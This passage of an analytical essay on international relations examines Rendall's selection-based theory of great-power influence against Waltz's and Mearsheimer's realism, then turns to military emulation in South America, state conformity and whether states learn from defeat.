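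Rendall says Sweden is a better model than Prussia for gaining security, but a worse one for gaining influence. Security was clearly not the priority of Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, during a crisis over Morocco in 1911. He complained that if Germany did not take a stronger stand, its people could make money in peace and "develop into ninnies."

This comparison illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it. Sweden had won its empire by fighting, and it lost its rank after its king, Charles XII, invaded Russia and suffered a crushing defeat in 1709. Its history therefore also shows that a state can lose its rank by taking large risks.

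Rendall illustrates the general point with a casino. People who lose large sums at Monte Carlo probably did not come to earn a steady income, though a visitor might think that someone had tricked them or that the odds were secretly in their favor. Even without knowing their motives, the visitor can predict that the people at the top tables will bet heavily, because only heavy bettors get to play there.

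The same gamble can be good for a state's influence and bad for its security. In this example, which uses invented figures, a great power is considering a bid to dominate its region, with a 30 percent chance of success.

| Outcome | Units of influence | Chance of surviving the century |
|---|---|---|
| No bid | 10 | 90% |
| Successful bid | 40 | 99% |
| Failed bid | 2 | 50% |

The bid raises expected influence from 10 to 13.4 units (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2) but lowers the chance of survival from 90 percent to about 65 percent. A state that cared only about influence should make the bid if its chance of success were above 21 percent, while one that cared only about survival would need a chance of about 82 percent.

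### Whether security is a reason to expand

Mearsheimer thinks that states gamble like this because they want security. He calls his theory offensive realism, as opposed to the defensive realism of Waltz and his followers, who think that aggression usually backfires. He lists its five assumptions in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interview with Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams. He assumes that the international system is anarchic, that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, that they want to survive, that great powers have some offensive military capability and, unlike Waltz, that great powers are rational.

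In this theory, competition works by giving leaders reasons to seek power, and it doesn't need to eliminate states that reason badly. States can't know how large a lead over their rivals would be safe, or how strong those rivals will be in twenty years. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* quotes Mearsheimer's conclusion that "the best way to ensure their security is to achieve hegemony now." The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes the disagreement among realists as being about whether states "satisfice," or settle for enough.

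Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that the theory wrongly treats national survival as an absolute goal because it neglects economics. Resources are scarce, so a government that spends more on its army has less for everything else. But a bid for hegemony can be a mistake even if survival is all that matters, as the table shows.

Such bids have a poor record. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), lists five rulers whose drives for dominance led other states to balance against them: Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. None achieved lasting control of Europe. Waltz can explain why they failed, but he has to regard the attempts as foolish. Mearsheimer expects great powers to seek regional hegemony, so the attempts fit his theory. Rendall reports that Mearsheimer considers even Hitler's and Japan's bids reasonable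 gambles given what was known at the time. Rendall calls this view of Hitler preposterous.

Given the payoffs in the table, the five failures are strong evidence against these bids having been good gambles for security. If the bids were independent and each had an 82 percent chance of success, all five would fail about once in 5,000 times, compared with nearly a third of the time if each had a 21 percent chance.

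Mearsheimer could reply that these states were in more danger to begin with. If a state had only a 60 percent chance of surviving without a bid, a 20 percent chance of success would be enough to justify one. The argument depends on how dangerous it would have been not to make a bid. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would outgrow them. But Germany was already the strongest state on the continent, and it is hard to believe that waiting was nearly as dangerous as losing a world war.

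These failures are a problem for Rendall too. A habit of making failed bids should lower a state's expected influence, unless the same habit brought large gains earlier. Prussia gained far more from Bismarck's three limited wars than Germany did from two world wars, so competition might favor states that take risks but know when to stop, which would be closer to Waltz's advice to seek an "appropriate" amount of power. Rendall answers that expansion can raise influence in the short run and reduce it later. This is true of Hitler's Germany, but the theory is hard to test unless someone specifies the period in advance.

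### Competition among politicians

If great powers act as if they wanted influence, they should often join a conqueror and share the spoils. More often they oppose him. Rendall attributes this to competition among politicians inside each state, which can favor different traits from competition between states.

Biologists have studied a similar conflict. In the mid-twentieth century, many thought that natural selection favored traits such as altruism because these traits helped a group of animals compete with other groups. Critics pointed out that selfish animals within each group tend to leave more offspring than altruists. Multilevel selection theory includes both selection between groups and selection within them, and either can be stronger.

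Rendall thinks Waltz overlooked the competition inside states. Waltz argued that "hardy political survivors" such as Saddam Hussein would not commit suicide by using nuclear weapons. But if leaders need risky policies to stay in power, those who survive politically will be the ones who adopt them.

Nationalism shows how competition between states and competition for influence within them can first conflict and then reinforce each other. The Napoleonic Wars proved that nationalism made states stronger, but it also threatened Europe's monarchs, who removed or sidelined the people who appealed to it. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use national feeling for their own purposes. Nationalism now helped politicians at home as well as states abroad, and as it spread, it contributed to two world wars.

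Rendall argues that democracy has since made domestic competition favor security. Most people value what they have more than what they might gain, and citizens pay for wars through their taxes and die in them. They therefore tend to elect cautious leaders, who oppose aggressors instead of joining them.

Domestic competition can reverse the effect of competition between states. Suppose hawks hold 80 percent of the offices in one state and 20 percent in its rival, and the two states start with equal influence. The hawkish state expands until it has 60 percent of their combined influence. If hawks keep the same share of offices within each state, their overall share, weighted by each state's influence, rises from 50 to 56 percent. But if voters meanwhile replace a quarter of the hawks in each state with doves, their overall share falls to 42 percent instead.

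But voters don't always choose what makes them safe. Waltz cites the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who said that his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935. British voters wanted peace, but slower rearmament left them less secure. Waltz also points out that elected legislatures have sometimes clamored for war. Rendall himself describes how Athenian politicians pursued private ambitions after Pericles died, which cost the city influence and safety. Competition for office can therefore favor caution, neglect or recklessness, depending on what wins support.

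### Worker-managed firms

If democracies put security first, one might expect states that pursue influence more aggressively to overtake them. Rendall explains why this has not happened by comparing democracies to firms that their workers own and manage. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that such firms should care more about staying in business than ordinary firms do, because their workers could lose both their jobs and their savings. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they can accept a higher risk that any one company will fail.

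Research that Rendall cites suggests that worker-managed firms give more priority to keeping jobs than their competitors do, but are not less productive or more likely to fail. This contradicts the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg's prediction that such firms would have to exploit workers as their competitors did or go broke. Worker-managed firms seem to be rare because people seldom start them. One possible reason they succeed is that workers who share the earnings have more reason to work hard and to see that their colleagues do too, so the firm needs fewer supervisors. The economist Gregory Dow thinks that higher productivity probably lets them survive without maximizing profit, at least in industries where they exist alongside conventional firms.

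Rendall thinks higher productivity gave the Western democracies the same advantage in the Cold War. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that democracy made these countries more productive. Countries may also become democratic because they are rich, just as workers may found firms mainly in industries that suit them.

The comparison also weakens Rendall's main argument. If worker-managed firms can last for decades without maximizing profit, competition leaves firms a good deal of freedom. Great powers may be just as free not to maximize their influence, especially if they are large and productive.

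### The United States after 1991

American policy after the Cold War is hard to reconcile with the theories of both Waltz and Mearsheimer. Realists had predicted that NATO would end when the Soviet threat did, but it took in new members instead. Waltz wrote that realists had underestimated "America's folly." He argued that the United States, with no rival to check it, could follow its impulses without much fear of short-run harm. He pointed to the arms makers who lobbied for expansion, and to President Bill Clinton's speeches promoting it in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of Eastern European descent. Waltz expected other states to balance against the United States eventually, but said that theory could not predict when.

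Mearsheimer also condemned NATO expansion for needlessly provoking Russia, and in 2018 he called the United States "addicted to war." These criticisms are a problem for his theory, because he had said in *Conversations in International Relations* that any strategically foolish act by a state contradicts it. Waltz can assign such acts to a separate theory of foreign policy, which Mearsheimer called an "escape hatch." Mearsheimer seems to use the same escape hatch when he explains American folly by the country's character.

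Rendall finds the behavior unsurprising. NATO expansion made Americans less secure by estranging Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons, but it increased their country's expected influence. Without expansionist beliefs, he argues, the United States would not have become the leading power, and Mearsheimer would be criticizing another country instead.

But on Waltz's account, Clinton was seeking votes, so democratic competition encouraged expansion in this case. Rendall partly allows for this, since he expects democratic voters to accept wars against weak opponents. They might accept new alliances for the same reason, if the danger seems remote. His theory then needs to predict when voters will restrain a government and when they will let it expand. Otherwise it can attribute expansion to competition abroad and restraint to competition at home, and no policy would be evidence against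 it.

Waltz also has an explanation that does not rely on American beliefs. According to Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues (2018) in *Neoclassical Realism and Its Critics*, he holds that great powers fight more wars than weaker states because of their position, not their national character. A state with worldwide interests and a large navy has more disputes to join.

The timing of America's rise partly supports Waltz. By Rendall's own account, the country had the resources of a great power by the end of the nineteenth century but developed the matching ideology only during the Second World War, so its beliefs may have been partly a result of its strength. But its position alone doesn't explain why such a strong country did so little with its power in the 1920s and 1930s. Rendall's distinction between power and influence is most useful for explaining this gap.

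### The missing rivalry in Western Europe

Germany, France and Britain fought or threatened one another for centuries, but they did not return to military rivalry when the Cold War ended. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that Europe would become less stable. America's *Offensive Realism* (2002), a magazine review of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, reports that he considered it likely that the United States would withdraw, Germany would emerge as a potential hegemon, and intense security competition would follow. The United States did not withdraw, so this version of the forecast has not been fully tested.

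Waltz also gives the United States much of the credit, arguing that a dominant power can suppress balancing among its allies and that Europeans found a distant leader easier to accept than a neighbor. Rendall credits democracy instead. Voters in these countries want security and prosperity, so a politician who proposed to challenge France for leadership of the continent would probably win little support. He notes that a shared fear of Russia explains some of the recent cooperation, but not the calm of earlier years.

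Rendall's explanation has the advantage of covering what these governments seem to want, and few of them seem to be straining to compete with one another. But American protection and democracy were both present throughout the period, so we can't tell from the peace which one mattered more. An American withdrawal would be a better test. Waltz and Mearsheimer would expect Western European states to start worrying about German strength, while Rendall would expect them to remain at peace as long as they stayed democratic.

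### Traits inferred from success

Rendall's theory, like Waltz's, has few cases to test it against. Only a few states have become great powers since 1815, among them Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. Most expanded as they rose, but they also had large populations or industrialized quickly. With so few cases, nobody can reliably separate the effect of their beliefs from that of their resources.

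Looking only at great powers makes this worse, because it leaves out expansionist states that failed, such as Paraguay. Suppose that 40 of 100 aspiring states are expansionist and that two of them become great powers, while three of the 60 cautious ones do. Both groups succeed 5 percent of the time, so expansionism makes no difference. But if the three successful cautious states became expansionist once they were strong, an observer would see five expansionist great powers and might conclude that expansion had made them powerful.

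As with foolish decisions, researchers would have to identify expansionist beliefs before they knew the result, from sources such as schoolbooks, officer training and parliamentary debates. Otherwise, they may infer the ideology from the conquests, since almost any country's past contains enough talk of national greatness that it could be used to explain a later empire.

For selection to act on beliefs, the beliefs also have to last. Rendall suggests that strategic culture, meaning a country's settled beliefs about international relations and the institutions that embody them, plays the part of genes. Russia's long imperial tradition fits this idea, but Germany and Japan fit it less well because both abandoned militarism within a generation after 1945. A large population or a good supply of coal usually lasts longer than an ideology, so selection may act more reliably on resources than on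 beliefs.

### Why influence is not coherence

Even if Rendall is right, competition would not make great powers coherent. A country might expand in one decade to spread its religion, in the next to protect its trade, and later because a weak president needed a victory. Its influence could grow throughout, even though these choices followed no stable ranking of outcomes. It might even conquer a province, give it up and conquer it again, and still keep its rank because it was rich. Rendall describes a pattern among great powers as a group, which doesn't show that any one of them has consistent aims.

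Competition also would not make states prudent in Waltz's sense. Rendall thinks Russia increased its expected influence in the short term by invading Ukraine, but he also calls the invasion reckless. In his theory, a state can owe its rank to habits that a government concerned with its citizens' safety would try to break.

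## Why states copy one another

States are too few and too long-lived for selection to change their habits quickly, whether it favors security or influence. If prudent conduct has spread widely, governments must have copied much of it. Waltz's term "socialization" covers two kinds of copying. A government may adopt a practice because it seems to work, which political scientists call emulation, or because other governments expect a respectable state to have it, which is conformity.

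Waltz's example of early Soviet diplomacy shows both reasons for copying. Leon Trotsky, the first Soviet foreign minister, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. In 1922 his successor, Georgy Chicherin, attended an international conference at Genoa in formal dress and signed a treaty with Germany in a nearby town. The treaty helped a weak and isolated government regardless of what anyone thought of its manners, while the formal dress helped only because other diplomats thought it proper.

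| | Emulation | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Who copies | States with dangerous rivals, if they can afford it | States that want acceptance, even if nobody threatens them |
| What they copy | Practices that seem to win wars or create wealth | Whatever respected states have, especially its visible parts |
| When they copy | After a rival grows stronger or war seems near | After a practice becomes standard, often at independence |

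Barry Posen, writing for Defense Priorities in 2022, attributed both socialization and emulation to competition. He argued that states that compete too hard meet resistance from others, and that states that don't compete at all also come under pressure. But if conformity has causes other than competition, states could become alike without any rivalry, and their similarity would be poor evidence for Waltz's theory.

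### Mass armies and patriotic schools

Posen made a detailed case for emulation in *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power* (1993). Revolutionary France drafted more men than its enemies' professional armies could match, but conscripts were useful only if they would fight without an officer watching them. Older armies kept soldiers in tight lines partly to stop them from running away. Skirmishers spread out, so they needed their own reasons to stay, and nationalism provided them. *War and Nationalism* (2015) quotes Posen's remark that the first mass army "depended ultimately upon a political revolution" whose ideology stressed the equality and community of all Frenchmen.

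A rival that wanted such an army therefore had to copy more than the draft. Posen argues that governments promoted literacy and patriotic teaching in schools largely because these made better soldiers. The timing of reforms often fits this argument. Prussia introduced general conscription and opened its officer corps to commoners in the years after Napoleon crushed it in 1806. France broadened military service and then made primary schooling free and compulsory in the dozen years after Prussia beat it.

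Other dates fit the military explanation less well. Frederick the Great ordered compulsory schooling in Prussia in 1763, long before the French Revolution, and Massachusetts required children to attend school from 1852 without any powerful army nearby. Military competition probably sped up the spread of schools and made their lessons more patriotic, but it can't have been the only cause.

Kadercan (2012) writes in *Military Competition and the Emergence of Nationalism* that neorealists usually see nationalism as a kind of technology for extracting soldiers and resources. He also considers rulers' need to survive politically. Nationalism threatened Europe's monarchs, so a state that was slow to copy it may still have understood it perfectly well.

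### Prussian instructors in South America

South America offers a better test, because Chile, Argentina and Brazil were watching one another and reformed their armies at different times. Resende-Santos (2007) used archives from all three countries to extend neorealism into a theory of why states imitate each other's military systems. The three countries had taken their naval practices from Britain. After 1871 they looked to Prussia for their armies, although they had previously admired the French. Copying the best navy and the best army from different countries looks much more like a search for what works than devotion to one prestigious power.

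Security threats seem to explain why they acted when they did. Andrew Kirkendall's review, quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), calls this explanation the book's main achievement. Chile had just beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific. The victory gave it new territory but made its neighbors more hostile, and Chileans feared imminent war with Argentina. They also knew that their army had won despite serious faults. According to *Ser mas que parecer* (2025), it was poorly organized and disciplined and fought in an outdated way. In 1884 the government decided to hire a foreign instructor, and Captain Emil Körner arrived from Germany the next year.

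In *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (2007), Resende-Santos says that Chile imported the Prussian army "wholesale" and set a standard by which its neighbors had to measure themselves. Ibarrola Zamora disputes this for the late 1880s in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra*, arguing that the government's reform plans did not follow the Prussian model and even discarded Körner's first measures. In the civil war of 1891, Körner joined the rebels, who won. Chile made its large purchases of German rifles and artillery later in the decade and introduced compulsory military service in 1900.

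If Ibarrola Zamora is right, the threat from Argentina helps explain why Chile hired Körner, but a civil war helped determine whether anyone followed his advice. This is evidence against a theory that explains copying mainly by outside pressure. It doesn't refute the theory, since tension with Argentina was also rising in the 1890s and gave the new government a reason to keep following his advice.

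Argentina relied on its old army for a decade after Chile began its reforms, and *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* (2007) says that lack of money was not the reason. The economy grew by an estimated 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1914. In 1896 the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that countries could no longer improvise armies. Argentina hired a German mission in 1899, although, Kirkendall notes, many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its ties to Chile. It adopted conscription in 1901. During this period, Argentina nearly went to war with Chile several times.

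Brazil was the slowest of the three, even though soldiers who knew how weak the army was held the presidency from 1889 to 1894. Civilians distrusted the military, and state governments were strong enough to obstruct compulsory service. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, argues that explaining this kind of variation requires considering both outside threats and a state's ability to extract resources from its society. Brazil's national government was weak at extracting resources, however well its presidents understood the danger.

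Peru fits the pattern even though it hired officers in the 1890s from France, the country that Prussia had defeated. Peru had lost territory to Chile and had good reason to copy a winner. France had borrowed heavily from Prussia after 1870, so Peruvians could learn much of the Prussian system without relying on the Prussians who had taught Chile. Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela learned the system secondhand by hiring Chileans.

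Governments also wanted stronger armies for use at home. In South America as a whole, major revolts led by people outside the state fell from about 22 a decade between 1830 and 1899 to about nine a decade over the next thirty years, as better armies made rebellion look hopeless. A president who feared rebels more than Argentina could have made the same reforms. The order in which Chile, Argentina and Brazil acted still supports Resende-Santos's explanation, because it follows their rivalry with one another. But three cases are too few to tell how much of the reform would have happened without foreign threats.

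### When a state cannot copy

A government can see that an innovation works and still be unable to adopt it. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt one, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and a military that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz calls this ability to change "organizational capital," by analogy with the part of a company's value that doesn't come from its buildings and machines.

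Aircraft carriers are expensive, and a navy must also learn to launch and land aircraft at sea, coordinate them with escorts and supply the whole group far from home. As Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power* recounts, most naval powers didn't try to match the American carrier fleet. They sided with the United States, gave up competing at sea, or bought submarines and missiles that could threaten carriers. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power* lists a move toward neutrality as another possible response. A state that doesn't build carriers may therefore be acting sensibly.

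Nuclear weapons cost a lot but require relatively little reorganization, since even a crude bomb gives its owner great power. A government can also spread the expense over many years. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. This helped Germany catch up, because it had fewer old ships to replace.

These differences affect how copying changes the balance of power. Horowitz expects expensive innovations to strengthen states that are already ahead and cheaper ones to threaten them. If so, competing states that copy one another won't necessarily become alike. For example, the leading power may build aircraft carriers while other states learn to hide from them.

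Horowitz's account of organizations has problems. He expects older ones to be more rigid, and he measures a military's age by the time since its country last changed regime or lost a major war. On this measure, Chile, which had just won a war, should have changed more slowly than Brazil, which overthrew its monarchy in 1889, but Chile changed faster. Horowitz did not design the measure for these armies, but the comparison suggests that fear of a neighbor can matter more than habit, and that a new regime can be too divided to reform.

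*Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, objects more broadly that Horowitz never quite defines organizational capital, so a reader may infer that a state had enough of it from the state's success. The review also argues that he pays too little attention to how badly states want an innovation. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, while South Korea gave up its program once the United States extended its nuclear protection. The best answer is that demand and capacity both matter. A poor country may spend enormous sums on a bomb if the threat is strong enough, but a navy needs more than money to learn to run a carrier.

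### The model of a proper state

Sociological institutionalists observe that countries with very different needs have remarkably similar governments. In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), John Meyer, John Boli, George Thomas and Francisco Ramirez imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on a remote island. They predict that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, official statistics, schools and citizens with formal rights. International organizations, professional experts and other governments would supply a ready-made model of what a country is, and the islanders would adopt it because they wanted to be a country. This would happen even if nobody conquered or outcompeted them.

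The model often fits local conditions badly, so Meyer and his colleagues expect a gap between what governments adopt on paper and what they do. A poor country might make schooling compulsory without having enough classrooms. A government that copied compulsory schooling purely for its results would build the classrooms first.

The political scientist Martha Finnemore found good evidence for this view in her 1993 study of science ministries and similar agencies. Few countries had one before the mid-1950s, but dozens created them over the next two decades, after UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, began to promote them. The number of scientists in a country and its spending on research did little to explain when it created one. The timing followed UNESCO's promotion rather than each country's own needs, as we would expect if states were conforming.

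In 1996, Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman applied the argument to weapons, where it is a greater challenge to realists. They argued that governments buy advanced weapons partly because these symbolize modernity and independence, much as flags do. A country might then want a few supersonic fighters even if cheaper equipment would protect it better. If they are right, purchases of the most glamorous weapons should depend less on threats than purchases of trucks and ammunition do.

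A handful of fighters can still have military uses. They can intercept a smuggler's plane, frighten rebels or give pilots the experience they will need if the air force expands. Generals may also want expensive aircraft to advance their careers or to profit from corruption, which has little to do with world opinion. To show that a purchase was symbolic, one therefore has to rule out several practical motives.

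### Three defenseless states

Jason Sharman looked for cases where military competition could hardly explain why states copy one another. *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015) draws on his fieldwork in Nauru, the Seychelles, and St Kitts and Nevis. Nauru has about 12,000 people and no army. The Seychelles has armed forces, but a few dozen armed men overthrew its government in 1977. None of the three could hold off a determined attack by even a medium-sized state.

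Sharman found that countries that can't compete in war had still adopted the standard forms of statehood. If war had made states alike, these countries should be freer to differ. They might share a foreign ministry, leave their courts to a neighbor or do without many of the usual institutions. Sharman concludes that sociological theory explains their similarity better than an economic account in which competition eliminates unusual states.

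A neorealist can answer that these countries face little threat and that Waltz never claimed to explain them. Nauru, for example, is not under threat of conquest, so its institutions aren't evidence of what states do under pressure. This is a fair defense of Waltz's theory of great powers. But a neorealist who makes it concedes that states can come to look alike without military competition, so similarity among larger states is weaker evidence of competition than it seems.

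Colonial inheritance is a more serious complication. Britain ruled the Seychelles until 1976 and St Kitts and Nevis until 1983, and Australia administered Nauru until 1968. Their courts, ministries and parliaments came largely from these rulers, so they may have kept what they had rather than copied other states. Later changes are better evidence of copying. The Seychelles became a one-party state in 1979, when many African countries had one-party rule, and returned to multiparty elections in the early 1990s, as many of those countries did. This looks like conformity, though pressure from aid donors probably contributed.

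States can also gain materially by conforming. Many governments give aid to recognized states and want their votes at the United Nations. In 2009 Nauru recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia supports, and Russia reportedly gave it $50 million in aid, more than $4,000 for each Nauruan. St Kitts and Nevis has sold citizenship to investors since 1984, which works only because other countries accept its passports. For these reasons, a shrewd government with no interest in looking respectable might well choose to be a standard state.

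In the nineteenth century, Western governments insisted that their citizens in Japan answer to Western consular courts, and refused to give up this privilege until Japan had legal codes they considered civilized. Japan wrote such codes, and the courts closed in 1899. Japan's leaders had also held Western-style balls for foreign diplomats, but these seem to have achieved much less. Recognition may even have helped some states survive.

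So a benefit doesn't prove that a government was emulating, since the benefit may have come from others' approval. But not every small society wants to adopt the standard model of a state. Anguilla once belonged to the same British colony as St Kitts and Nevis. In 1967 its people expelled the St Kitts police, and they eventually managed to stay under British rule. They found that they could do without a state of their own, which suggests that the standard model has less appeal than Meyer's imagined island implies.

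### Officer schools and spiked helmets

Chile copied the Prussian system of officer training, which gave its army better officers. It also copied the Prussian spiked helmet, which its military cadets still wear on parade, although the spike was no use in battle. It is hard to explain both choices with a single reason for copying.

But a careful state might have copied the helmets too, because uniforms may affect recruits' pride and discipline. Suppose a much better army was worth $100 million to Chile and the helmets cost $100,000. The helmets were worth buying if there was more than a one in a thousand chance that the reform would fail without them.

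States that copied only part of the Prussian system are more revealing. British infantry began wearing spiked helmets in 1878, and American infantry adopted them for dress uniform in 1881. Yet neither army had a Prussian-style general staff until the first decade of the twentieth century, and neither country drafted men for the First World War until after it had joined the fighting. Neither Britain nor the United States faced a powerful army across a land border. They copied the cheap, visible part and ignored the expensive parts, while Chile and Argentina, which feared each other, paid for conscription, weapons and foreign training.

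This pattern suggests that states adopted the expensive reforms because of threats and the uniform because of prestige. Military success also helped create that prestige. American soldiers wore French-style caps in the 1860s, when France's army was considered the best in Europe, and the fashion changed after Prussia defeated France. Conformity therefore gives Waltz's argument some indirect support, because states often learn from winners what is respectable. But fashions can outlast the success that started them. Chile's cadets kept their German-style helmets after Germany lost two world wars, whereas Brazil hired a French military mission in 1919, the year after France and its allies won the first.

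### What copying shows about the copier

A government that copies a successful practice can meet the as-if standard without much thought, provided the practice suits its situation. Chile's government put more thought into reform. It examined its army's faults just after winning a war, when governments rarely have much incentive to do so. But *Ser mas que parecer* suggests that it chose a German instructor very probably because of the influence of Guillermo Matta, its envoy in Berlin. If so, the government decided to reform on the basis of evidence but chose its model partly because of one diplomat's connections.

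Copying can also spread a mistake. Suppose governments decide one after another whether to adopt a new kind of army, and each has its own advice that is right 60 percent of the time. The first two follow their advice and make the same choice. The third reasonably follows them even if its own advice points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later government does the same, so fifty adopters provide no more evidence than two. When the first two agree, there is about a 31 percent chance (0.16 / 0.52) that they are both wrong and that every later government repeats their mistake, even though each reasoned well.

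Even a useful practice can serve some of a state's goals and damage others. Better armies made South American governments safer from rebels and neighbors, but not from their own officers. Kirkendall notes that civilian governments introduced the changes, which weakened civilian authority over the military. In 1930 General José Félix Uriburu, who had trained in Germany, overthrew Argentina's elected president.

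The habits that Waltz hoped would spread are harder to copy than an army. A visiting officer can bring home a training manual or a plan for a staff college, but he can't easily bring home the judgment that led Bismarck to stop after 1871, and may not even notice it. Chile and Argentina both built armies on the Prussian model and came close to using them against each other. In 1902 they settled instead, a choice neither had learned from its German instructors, and agreed to limit their navies and accept British arbitration of their border.

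## Whether states learn from defeat

A government that can't copy good judgment from other states might still learn it from its own disasters. This would greatly help Waltz's argument, because a state that learns from a lost war changes its habits without being eliminated or needing a successful neighbor to copy.

Whether states learn from defeat depends partly on what counts as learning. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, defines it as a change in beliefs that comes from experience, whether or not the new beliefs are better. He wants to explain why policies change, and wrong lessons change policies too. In 1807, for example, Britain captured the fleet of neutral Denmark at Copenhagen, and by Levy's account memories of this influenced German decisions for a century. Fear of a similar attack may have made German leaders more careful or merely more suspicious, and either change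 would count as learning. Waltz's argument depends on a narrower kind of learning, in which experience makes a state's conduct more prudent.

### What useful learning requires

Sharman names five conditions for learning that improves performance: frequent feedback, an environment that changes slowly, simple causes, strong incentives to do well, and the ability to reform. A bakery meets all five. It sells bread every day to much the same customers, the baker can usually tell why a loaf failed, she loses money when it does, and she can change the recipe the next day.

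Wars between great powers are too rare to provide much feedback. A European officer who joined his army in 1872 could retire without seeing one. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a 2025 study of about 2,000 national security officials, describes an ideal test of military judgment, in which a researcher would collect all the battles where generals gave themselves a 70 percent chance of success and check whether they won about 70 percent of them. This is hard to do because important events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty, and the most important judgments are often secret. The study found the officials' intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident," as one might expect of people who rarely find out how good their estimates were.

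Even a government that reasons perfectly can't learn much from one war. Suppose governments with a sound military doctrine win 70 percent of their wars, those with a bad one win 30 percent, and a government starts with no idea which kind it has. After one defeat, it should think there is a 70 percent chance that its doctrine is bad. After a second, the chance rises to about 84 percent, but by then a generation may have passed. A company can learn faster by deliberately risking small failures. Levy mentions this "strategy of small losses" and says it suits managers better than statesmen who face threats to national security.

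Conditions also change between wars, so a lesson from one may not hold in the next. French soldiers held Verdun against Germany in 1916, and from 1930 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of modern forts along its eastern border. Relying on strong defenses was a reasonable lesson to draw from the First World War, but by 1940 tanks were faster and aircraft could support them. That year, German tanks went around the main defenses through the Ardennes forest.

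The causes of defeat are also complicated. In 1918 a German could have blamed the British blockade, the submarine campaign that brought in the United States, the failed spring offensive, weak allies or the socialists at home. Someone who blamed the submarine campaign would want a more cautious foreign policy, while someone who blamed the socialists would want to crush them before the next war.

States seem to have a strong incentive to learn from defeat, since a lost war can destroy them, but the people who make the decisions may not suffer the consequences. Van Evera (2002), in *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas*, points out that General Joffre kept his command after France's terrible losses in August 1914. Britain made General Haig an earl and gave him £100,000, despite his disastrous offensives at the Somme and Passchendaele. Haig's side had won the war, which made it easier to overlook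 how many of his soldiers had died.

Defeat helps a state most by making it more able to reform. It can discredit or remove the people who blocked change, as it did in Prussia after 1806, whereas victory usually leaves the same generals in charge. But a defeat can be so complete that the state has no government left to carry out reforms, as in Germany in 1945.

These conditions are much easier to meet during a long war than between wars. Armies on the western front fought constantly, and by 1918 both sides coordinated infantry, artillery and aircraft far better than in 1914. Their governments had no comparable practice in deciding whether to start a war, a judgment Waltz cares about more.

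### Small states after the world wars

Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, tested whether past experience or present danger better explained small states' alliances in the twentieth century. Stephen Walt's theory that states balance against threats implies that a small state should look for a powerful ally when a dangerous neighbor appears. Reiter proposed instead that governments draw simple lessons about which policies work, mostly from enormous events such as world wars, and keep to those lessons in peacetime even when the level of danger changes.

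He examined whether small states preferred neutrality or an alliance with a great power after each world war. He counted neutrality as a failure if the neutral country had been invaded, since the main purpose of neutrality was to stay out of the war. For countries that had fought as allies, he compared their wartime losses with their gains in the peace settlement, using population as an admittedly crude measure. He counted a country as preferring an alliance if it wanted one but no great power would accept it. He also looked at each country only at intervals, because a country that has an ally one year usually has one the next, and counting every year would overstate the amount of evidence.

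Reiter found that a country's experience in the previous world war very strongly predicted its choice. The level of threat had only marginal effects, which may even have been the opposite of what Walt's theory implies. Adding seven other variables to the two that measured experience improved the fit by an amount that chance alone would produce about 4 percent of the time. In another test, of four variables, chance would produce as large an improvement about a quarter of the time. So the evidence that threat mattered at all is fairly weak.

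Reiter's book *Crucible of Beliefs* (1996) adds case studies and makes the stronger claim that leaders ignore the level of threat and instead try to avoid past mistakes and repeat past successes. Reiter asks why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. Germany had invaded the first three in 1940 despite their neutrality, and the others had stayed out of the war. Norway and Sweden are a particularly good comparison because both were near the Soviet Union. In 1948 and 1949 they discussed a Scandinavian defense union, but Sweden wanted it to be neutral, Norway wanted ties with the West, and the talks failed.

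It is less clear that these governments learned well. Suppose a war involves ten neutral countries and an aggressor invades five of them. All ten governments could learn from the whole group that neutrality failed half the time. But if each looks only at its own case, five conclude that neutrality works and five that it doesn't. Reiter notes that a government that considered other countries' experience relevant would draw a less biased lesson by learning from all of them, but most governments don't seem to have done this.

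A state's own experience could still be its best guide if it reflected something lasting about the state's position. Belgium lies on an easy route between Germany and France, while Switzerland is protected by the Alps. A government that expected geography to matter in the next war as it had in the last was reasoning well, and Reiter's measures of threat may have missed some of the danger from location. Ireland also objected to joining an alliance with Britain while the island remained divided, a reason unrelated to the war.

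Some countries did not follow the pattern. Belgium gave up its alliance with France in 1936, mainly because of domestic politics, although its neutrality had failed in 1914. Most of the other exceptions were not democracies, perhaps because a dictator can more easily ignore what the public remembers. Sweden was later a different kind of exception, because staying out of alliances had served it well and nobody had attacked it. It still applied to join NATO in May 2022, less than three months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Sweden was either responding to the threat, as Walt would expect, or learning from another country's disaster, and both are more prudent than clinging to the lesson of 1945.

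### Vivid events and analogies

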